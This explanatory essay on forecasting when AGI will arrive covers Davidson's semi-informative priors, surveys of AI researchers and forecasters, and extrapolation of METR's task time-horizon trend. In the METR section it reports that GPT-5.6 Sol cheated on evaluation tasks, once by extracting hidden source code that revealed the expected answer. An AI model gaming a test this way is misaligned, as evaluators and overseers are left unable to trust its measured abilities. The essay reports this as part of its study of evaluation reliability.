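He began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen on each of the last N days. Laplace put the chance of another sunrise at (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if the person had already seen one sunrise and one day without a sunrise before starting to count. By the end of 2020, AI researchers had tried and failed to build AGI for 64 years, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance over the next 16 years.

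Those figures are too high, because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten. Anyone who knew how ambitious research projects usually go would have expected it to take longer.

Davidson's remedy was to change the imaginary observations. Let f, the first-trial probability, be the chance that the first year succeeds. If f is 1/300, the person starts as if they had already seen one success and 299 failures. After n years of real failures, they have one success in 1/f + n observations:

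chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (1/f + n)

To find the chance over several years, write a for 1/f + n. The chance that next year fails is (a − 1)/a. If it does fail, n goes up by one, so the chance that the following year also fails is a/(a + 1), then (a + 1)/(a + 2), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together for m years, each top number after the first cancels the bottom number before it, which leaves (a − 1)/(a + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

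chance of success within m years = m ÷ (1/f + n + m − 1)

With f at 1/300 and 64 failures, the chance of AGI in the sixteen years after 2020 is 16 ÷ (300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%. For the ten years after 2026, it is 10 ÷ (300 + 70 + 9), or 2.6%. The second figure assumes that 2026 ends without AGI, which Brockman and Huang would dispute.

Seventy years of failure have only a small effect here. They lower the chance for the next year from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, because someone who thought at the outset that AGI might well take centuries has little reason to be surprised that it didn't come in seventy years. The choice of f matters much more:

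| First-trial probability | Sixteen years after 2020 | Ten years after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson chose f using reference classes, the sets of similar cases that an outside view relies on. He gave most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 scientific and technological successes, which had taken a median of 75 years. To adjust for the absence of failures from the list, he took 25% as a conservative estimate of the chance of AGI within a century of effort, which gives an f of 1/300. A more optimistic estimate, a 50% chance within fifty years, gives 1/50.

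His other classes gave rougher limits. He counted two past developments that transformed work and society as much as AGI might, which suggested an f below 1/130. He set another limit at 1/100 because, if scientists in 2020 were pursuing ten transformative technologies, a high f for each would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs per decade. AI Impacts had found that a notable unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a given year. The conjectures had the best data, but he considered them the least relevant because proving a theorem is unlike building AGI.

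He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

The start date matters much less. With f at 1/300, moving it from 1956 to 2000, roughly when a brain's worth of computing power became affordable, raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, cuts the chance to 0.2% if every year counts equally. But that treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year in the 1990s. When Davidson weighted the years by the pace of technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counted as only 139 modern years, and the chance rose to 3.1%.

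### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI as one trial. He used percentages because he had little idea, even to within a factor of ten, how much work AGI would take. On this measure, going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years counts as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

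He estimated that AI research had grown about 11% a year, which puts more trials into each year and raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. If it had grown at 4.3% a year, the average for American research as a whole, the chance would have been the same as with calendar years.

He also counted each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power that anyone had used to develop an AI system. Its price was falling and companies were spending more on it, so he expected many such trials by 2036. Some of these calculations also used rough estimates of the computing done by a human brain or by evolution. The table gives his results for AGI by 2036:

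| What counts as a trial | Low f | Central f | High f | High f, start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall estimate, Davidson gave a 30% weight to each of the three measures and 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then shifted weight away from the versions that had given AGI the highest probability of arriving by 2020. His central estimate was an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%.

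He also calculated that the 8% falls to 4.6% if AGI has not arrived by 2025. By most standards it had not, so 4.6% is the better figure to use today, although it depends on his old assumptions about spending. In his conservative scenario, the largest training run would cost no more than $100 million by 2036, but Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. Faster spending has a mixed effect in this model, because it means more trials to come but also more that have already failed.

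### Who picks the reference class

Davidson chose his four classes because he could get a number from them, not because they were the most relevant. His academic reviewers suggested others, including hard business problems and "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality, teleportation, cheaply turning lead into gold and flying to the moon. The moon landing shows that such ambitions can succeed, but a forecaster who put AGI in this class would probably choose a much lower f.

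A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum announcement *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the method should give similar odds to other technologies in the same classes, such as mind reading or medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson had the same worry, so he set a limit based on the number of breakthroughs per decade.

He also argued that the method would not give similar odds to stranger cases, such as the philosopher's stone. No serious scientific field is trying to find it, people searched for it for many centuries, and there is more reason to think it impossible, whereas human beings show that general intelligence can exist. This answers the comparison with alchemy well, but not the comparison with life extension, which serious scientists do pursue. To be consistent, one would have to accept that life extension also has a chance of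 a few percent.

Davidson also admitted that his judgements might not reflect a small change in the definition of AGI. This is a weakness, given how much experts' forecasts shift with small changes in wording.

### Whether seventy years are seventy equal trials

The model treats each year as a separate attempt with the same unknown chance of success, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains. Taken literally, this is false. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because researchers build on earlier work and many steps had to come first. One reader of the version on the forum LessWrong, *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, doubted that there was a clear-cut "first trial" and called the resulting probability useless.

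Part of this complaint can be answered, because the first-trial probability is shorthand for a judgement about a much longer period, such as a 25% chance of success within a century. Forecasters who start from that judgement get practically the same result whether they divide the century into years or months.

In reply to a review by Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, Davidson addressed the problem that AGI was not equally likely in every year. One remedy is to start counting later, for example in 1966, once success had become at least conceivable. He also built versions of his model in which AGI requires several separate achievements. With the chance of success within the first century kept at 25%, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. Requiring more achievements makes success less likely in the early decades, so more of the 25% falls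 in later decades, including the present one.

These versions assume that nobody knows how many of the achievements are still missing. Davidson showed how much the number matters in another calculation, using Laplace's generous f of 1/2. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 20% with one achievement missing, but only 0.8% with three missing, all unrelated and all attempted since 1956. A paradigm shift advocate who can show that current systems lack several unrelated abilities therefore has a strong argument for a later date. But that argument depends on evidence about AI systems, which Davidson had deliberately excluded, and progress on one missing ability may well help with the others.

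His last reply was that the choice of model hardly matters. He thought any reasonable alternative with the same assumptions about difficulty and effort would change the result by less than a factor of two, though he admitted his argument for this wasn't conclusive. In any case, the uncertainty about f is much larger than that.

### Once there is direct evidence

Davidson imagines a forecaster who has never seen a chess program or a chatbot. He said that the more real forecasters trust the evidence from such systems, the less they should rely on his figures. Similarly, if Apple had already announced the release date of the next iPhone, it would be silly to estimate it from the history of consumer electronics.

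Nobody has announced a date for AGI that settles the matter in this way, so the starting probability still makes a difference. Suppose a forecaster finds evidence from test scores and trends that is ten times as likely if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it won't. If f is 1/300, this evidence raises the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 from 2.6% to 21%. The result is 9% if f is 1/1000 and 37% if f is 1/100. If the evidence were a hundred times as likely, the chance would be 48% with f at 1/1000, 73% with f at 1/300 and 86% with f at 1/100.

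Forecasters also have to avoid using the same evidence twice. If they have already counted the growth of computing power as extra trials, they can't also treat it as new evidence. And no one choosing f in the 2020s can fully forget what they know about AI. Davidson sometimes checked his inputs by asking whether the final probabilities looked reasonable, so his starting point is probably less independent of later evidence than an isolated forecaster's would be.

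Holden Karnofsky wrote that work like Davidson's was "basically about rebutting the idea that there's a giant burden of proof", in an email that the economist Tyler Cowen published on his blog, Marginal Revolution (*Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*, 2022). For this purpose, whether the right figure is 2% or 8% matters much less than how strong an assumption someone needs to dismiss a near date without examining it.

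By the formula, the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 is below 1% only if f is below 1/921. A person with that view would have said in 1956 that AGI had no better than even odds of arriving within about 920 years of steady effort. Some people may have good reasons for thinking so, but seventy years of failure are not enough to justify it. Suspecting that AGI is impossible doesn't lower the chance much either. Starting with a 20% chance of impossibility reduced Davidson's estimate from 4.2% to 3.2%.

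The calculation doesn't support a confident near-term claim either. To reach even odds, someone who starts from 2.6% needs evidence that is about 37 times as likely if AGI is coming within ten years as if it isn't. A doubter may well conclude that nobody has such evidence, but only after looking at the evidence the forecasters offer.

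## What surveys of experts show

A forecaster who starts from a chance of a few percent can look for further evidence in what AI researchers expect. The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts. In four surveys, its head, Katja Grace, has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences almost the same questions. The table shows the date by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers.

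| Answers collected | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the latest survey. AI Impacts published that survey in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports the survey's dates.

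Over eight years, experts' expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the fall came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. But in 2023 AI Impacts also invited researchers who had published at six venues, up from two, so a different mix of respondents may explain part of the change.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a forecast that gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Anyone who cites the 2047 date as evidence that experts rule out an early arrival is omitting the 10% chance by 2027.

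The survey's date of 2047 is calculated from respondents' answers, and may not be a year that any of them wrote down. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Suppose three researchers put the chance of success by 2047 at 10%, 30% and 90%. The mean is 43% and the median is 30%, so choosing one over the other can move the headline date by years even when the answers are the same.

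### The effect of wording

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) randomly assigned respondents to questions about either tasks or occupations. It calls the milestone for tasks high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the milestone for occupations "full automation of labor". AI Impacts told both groups to consider whether the machines are feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts them.

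The 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task, and in the next survey the gap was still 56 years. But an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If anything, the occupations should come first, because many tasks are not part of anyone's job. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

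Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a later date. But respondents were told to ignore adoption, so this explanation can only be right if many of them overlooked that instruction. The order of the questions may also matter. People in the occupations group first gave dates for particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Having just thought about the hardest cases, they may well have given later dates than people considering "every task" in the abstract.

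Whatever the cause, people with a worked-out view of when machines will reach human level would have given compatible answers to the two questions. Most respondents probably have no such view and form an opinion while filling in the survey. Sarma and colleagues report that smaller differences in how a survey asks about the same milestone can shift the predicted date by 10 to 15 years, while the predicted date for tasks moved by only five years between the last two surveys.

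The exact years therefore deserve little weight. Changes in the forecasts over time are better evidence, because AI Impacts keeps its wording nearly constant, but they were uneven at first. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks hardly changed, while the date for occupations moved almost thirty years later. Since then, both dates have moved much earlier.

### Who answers, and how old the answers are

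For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. It then removed the people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

Grace defends these response rates in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Another recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%.

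A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. To reduce that risk, AI Impacts paid people to take part and described the topic in its 2023 invitation simply as "the future of AI progress". Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than others, so correcting for this would make the forecast date earlier. But most of the checks in the *FAQ* concern answers about human extinction, and they don't rule out that people excited by fast progress were more likely to reply.

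Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented as well, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. If these researchers expect human-level AI sooner than academics do, the published median is later than the median for the whole field would be.

The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still had to treat the October 2023 survey as the most recent large one. None of the respondents had seen Astra, ARC-AGI-3 or the Navier–Stokes claim. Many would probably give earlier dates today, but the old answers don't show how much earlier.

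### Surveys that people mistake for dates

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. Barfield (*Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’*, 2025) contrasts this result with the near-term claims of Altman and Amodei and says it appears to support LeCun.

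The survey result supports LeCun's view of the method, but the question did not mention a date. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one more idea may expect somebody to have it next year or in 2080. LeCun himself doubts the method but has given a fairly early date. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague, since respondents could disagree about whether training a language model to reason at length counts as scaling or as something new.

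A smaller poll shows that researchers can doubt current methods and still give early dates for AGI. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Just over 52% said that reaching AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. But 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% expected it in three to five years. Those three groups make up 66% of the sample, so at least 18% must have said both that AGI requires a breakthrough and that it exists already or will within five years. The sample is too small to show how common this combination is among AI researchers.

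A similar misunderstanding led to a public quarrel in 2016. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wanted to rebut the warnings in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The book relied partly on a survey from 2012 and 2013, which Müller and Bostrom describe in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025, first published about a decade earlier). The median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Two of the four groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed came from conferences on the theory of AI and on AGI, and Etzioni had good reason to doubt that people at such meetings were typical of the field.

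He therefore polled AAAI fellows, whom the society had honoured for their research, and published the results in MIT Technology Review. He asked when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty replied:

- none chose the next ten years
- 6 chose 10 to 25 years
- 54 chose more than 25 years
- 20 chose never

Etzioni added the last two groups together and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. He presented this as evidence that the experts did not consider superintelligence a threat.

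Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied in the same magazine. Etzioni's reasoning would wrongly imply that Russell and Bostrom were not worried about the danger. Russell, one of the best-known people warning about it, had chosen "more than 25 years" in the poll, and Bostrom had written that the dates in his own survey were, if anything, too early.

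Dafoe and Russell read the poll correctly. Its third option covered every date after 2041, so it grouped people who expected superintelligence in 2045 with people who expected it in 2500. Etzioni also drew a conclusion about danger from a question about timing. His poll was still useful because it showed that very few of the fellows who replied expected superintelligence within 25 years.

### The LEAP panel

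The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. It puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. In the spring of 2026 it asked them about AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

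- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by human performance in 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A system that did every desk job as well as the average employee would fail the first condition, although it would pass Nilsson's employment test for those jobs. But LEAP's definition, unlike HLMI, ignores manual work and allows a machine to cost more than a person. A footnote to the same article describes the standard differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Given the results on tasks and occupations, this discrepancy probably matters.

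The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying each probability by 80% removes the assumption and gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. By this estimate the chance reaches 50% in about 2057, so quoting 2050 as the experts' even-odds date is several years too early. The calculation is approximate because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

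A 20% chance by 2039 is well above the starting probability in the previous section, though far from a confident near-term claim. Davidson's formula, with his best guess of 1/300, gives 3.4% for the 13 years after 2026. Raising that to 20% takes evidence about seven times as likely if AGI is coming by 2039 as if it isn't. In effect, the median expert thinks the evidence is at least moderately strong, although Davidson's definition of AGI differs slightly from the survey's.

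LEAP also asked panellists to estimate whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and that agreement could come years after the machine in question goes on sale. The institute had described the answers to an earlier question of this type as ordinary probabilities, but it corrected its report in November 2025 after a reader objected.

The median also hides a good deal of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to differences between experts, so even the members of a perfectly representative panel would disagree.

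### Company staff, academics and forecasters

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a much lower chance than experts did that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. By the spring of 2026 the order had reversed, and superforecasters on LEAP gave a median date of 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. The two projects used different people and different questions, but superforecasters can no longer be cited as expecting AGI much later than experts do.

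Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a prediction, are earlier still. In late July 2026, the forecast for its "first general AI system" question was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters, and the forecast for an easier version was August 2028. Sarma and colleagues note that such forecasts used to be about fifty years away. Part of the gap between Metaculus and LEAP comes from what they ask people to forecast. A machine could meet Metaculus's criteria by passing a fixed set of tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car, without outperforming skilled professionals in every desk job. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may be more inclined to forecast it.

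Company leaders tend to give the earliest dates. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, one of Armstrong's co-authors, told Barfield that the gap may simply reflect people's career choices. Someone who is very optimistic about current techniques is more likely to join a company that is spending heavily on them, while a researcher who thinks they are a dead end has a reason to stay at a university.

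If this is right, the gap existed before people took their jobs, and it is weak evidence about which side is correct. Company staff do have the advantage of seeing new models months before outsiders do. But they may also have motives for sounding confident, and academics have reputations to protect.

### When expert judgement deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein disagreed for years about expert intuition. Kahneman had studied its failures, while Klein had studied firefighters and others who made good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that expert intuition deserves trust when the subject is regular enough to learn and the expert has had many chances to learn it from prompt, clear feedback. Weather forecasters meet both conditions for tomorrow's rain because they forecast it every day and find out the next day whether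 they were right.

Predicting when human-level AI will arrive doesn't meet the second condition, because it can arrive only once and a researcher who says 2042 will get no decisive feedback for years. Researchers also disagree about whether the subject is regular enough, since some expect steady progress and others are waiting for an idea that nobody has had. A large sample doesn't solve the problem, because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Any error that the respondents share remains, and people who read the same papers and follow the same news are likely to share some.

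The same researchers do get quick feedback on other questions. They constantly run experiments that show within days or weeks whether a training method works. Their opinion that current methods have a particular weakness therefore deserves more trust than their date for AGI. By this reasoning, the AAAI result is better evidence than a median forecast year, although academics rarely have the money to train much larger models, as companies do, and see what happens.

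LEAP includes questions with near deadlines to bring forecasting closer to Kahneman and Klein's conditions. In the spring survey, for example, forecasters predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of 2026. Before the survey had closed, METR, which measures this, reported a result close to the median forecast. Such feedback can teach forecasters how fast AI is improving on a benchmark, but they still have to judge for themselves how far success on that benchmark is from human-level AI.

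The people who run the surveys make modest claims for them. The 2023 survey team wrote that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth", in a passage quoted by Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. Grace's main defence in the *FAQ* is that people often claim to know what AI researchers think, and a survey can test those claims. She is referring to the claim that nobody in the field worries about human extinction, but surveys can also test claims about dates. They show, for example, that it is wrong to say no serious researcher expects human-level AI soon.

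## Extending measured trends into the future

One way to estimate when AI will reach human level is to measure what AI systems can do, plot the results against time and extend the line. The best-known such plot, from the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), shows growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies have competed for high scores on it, and some people say, with perhaps only slight exaggeration, that it is holding up the world's stock markets.

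### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person about 3 seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty takes eight hours.

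METR had professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks. It set the length of each of these tasks at the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, and researchers estimated the lengths of the other 21. Each AI agent then tried every task about eight times, and a program scored each attempt as a success or a failure.

An agent usually succeeds less often as tasks get longer. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its successes against the logarithm of task length:

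chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are fitted for each agent. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The chance is 80% when (t/h)^β equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/β). Both horizons come from the same curve, and β determines the ratio between them.

On the original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first is 10.7 times the second, which gives a slope β of about 0.58 (from 4^(1/β) = 10.7). With this slope, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. The curve gives Opus 4.5 a 33% chance on a sixteen-hour task. It also implies a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but METR doesn't report horizons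 at that level because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

### From twelve hours to a working month

The table's early figures come from Kwa and colleagues, and the later ones come from journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The last row comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

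| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). Using only models from 2024, they got 143 days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months. In the table, the horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, or one doubling every 4.7 months, which is close to the two faster figures.

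Kwa and colleagues extended the line to one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees begin to be useful after about that long, so an AI with this horizon might be able to learn its way around a company as a person does. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the calculation is:

167 ÷ 12 = 13.9, and log₂ 13.9 = 3.8 doublings

If the horizon doubles every four months, AI would take about 15 months to reach a one-month horizon, getting there in spring 2027. At seven months per doubling, it would take about 27 months, until spring 2028.

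These dates look more precise than they are, because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Starting from 5 hours, the wait is 20 months at the faster pace and 35 at the slower one. Starting from 66 hours, it is 5 or 9 months. This one measurement is therefore compatible with any date from July 2026 to early 2029.

The interval also makes it hard to tell whether progress has sped up. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. If the horizon had doubled every 207 days from then on, the best model in February 2026 would have reached about five hours. Opus 4.6's central estimate is more than twice that, but five hours is just inside the interval. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

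### Too few long tasks

To find a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. In January 2026 METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. Only five of the set's 228 tasks take sixteen hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable.

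Cheating makes the results even less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated such runs, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or 18 months of progress at the four-month pace. METR doesn't consider either figure reliable. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly.

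METR has since changed its methods. In September METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on only five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and includes much longer tasks than the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at programming. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

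METR has also tried measuring progress in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and human workers would achieve the same improvement. METR used the same kind of training contest, in which it estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. Six models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made meaningful progress, with gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The models started from a program that people had already improved many times, so few easy gains were left. Still, the task is close to the work of AI researchers, and models with horizons of many hours on METR's older tasks did not make many hours' worth of progress on it.

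### The choice of success rate

An assistant that fails half the time may be useful if its mistakes are easy to spot and a second attempt takes little time or money. But second attempts help less than they would if the assistant had a 50% chance of success on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where trying again could help.

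Requiring a higher success rate makes the projected dates later. Todd put the best 80% horizon in April 2026 at three hours, and the technology writer Ramez Naam put Mythos Preview's at four. Reaching 167 hours from those levels would take 5.4 to 5.8 doublings, or about two years at one doubling every four months.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon. On METR's tasks, then, the choice of success rate changes when the trend reaches a one-month horizon but hardly affects how fast the horizon grows, though this may not be true of ordinary work.

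### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of earlier conversations or of a company's habits. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as scarce resources or an environment that changes during the work. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they had improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. This suggests that messiness may delay automation without stopping the trend. However, even the messiest tasks were scored automatically. In later work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

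How long a task takes people also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix some real problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. METR therefore recommends reading a two-hour horizon as what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes 9 to 17 months to grow by a factor of 5 to 18.

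Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Problems with the sample would affect the height of the line more than its slope. If the workers METR timed all took three times too long, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would be the same. The slope would be wrong only if the bias grew or shrank with task length.

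Others question whether the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty at all. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but calls this premise flawed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested it by estimating how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems and comparing that with human time. Over the whole set, human time was a good guide. But between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI than shorter ones, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Much of the apparent leap from GPT-4's time horizon of 4 minutes to o1's 40 falls within this easier range.

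Nguyen and Fithian accept that the horizon has grown exponentially so far. But METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in the same way on longer ones. A working month is more than five times that length. They also cite two studies, one on understanding video and another on a broad range of economically relevant tasks, in which the time humans needed for a task was a poor predictor of AI's success. Marcus's objection is therefore fairly weak for METR's tasks but strong for many others.

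METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. METR's tasks closely resemble only one of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample, computer programmer.

### Data from inside OpenAI and Google

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) compares the METR trend with data from AI companies. OpenAI has published its agents' success rates on tasks of various lengths set by its researchers, and Google has published a similar chart for a single period. Naam calculates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. At the same success rate, an extrapolation of METR's results predicts tasks of roughly six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long).

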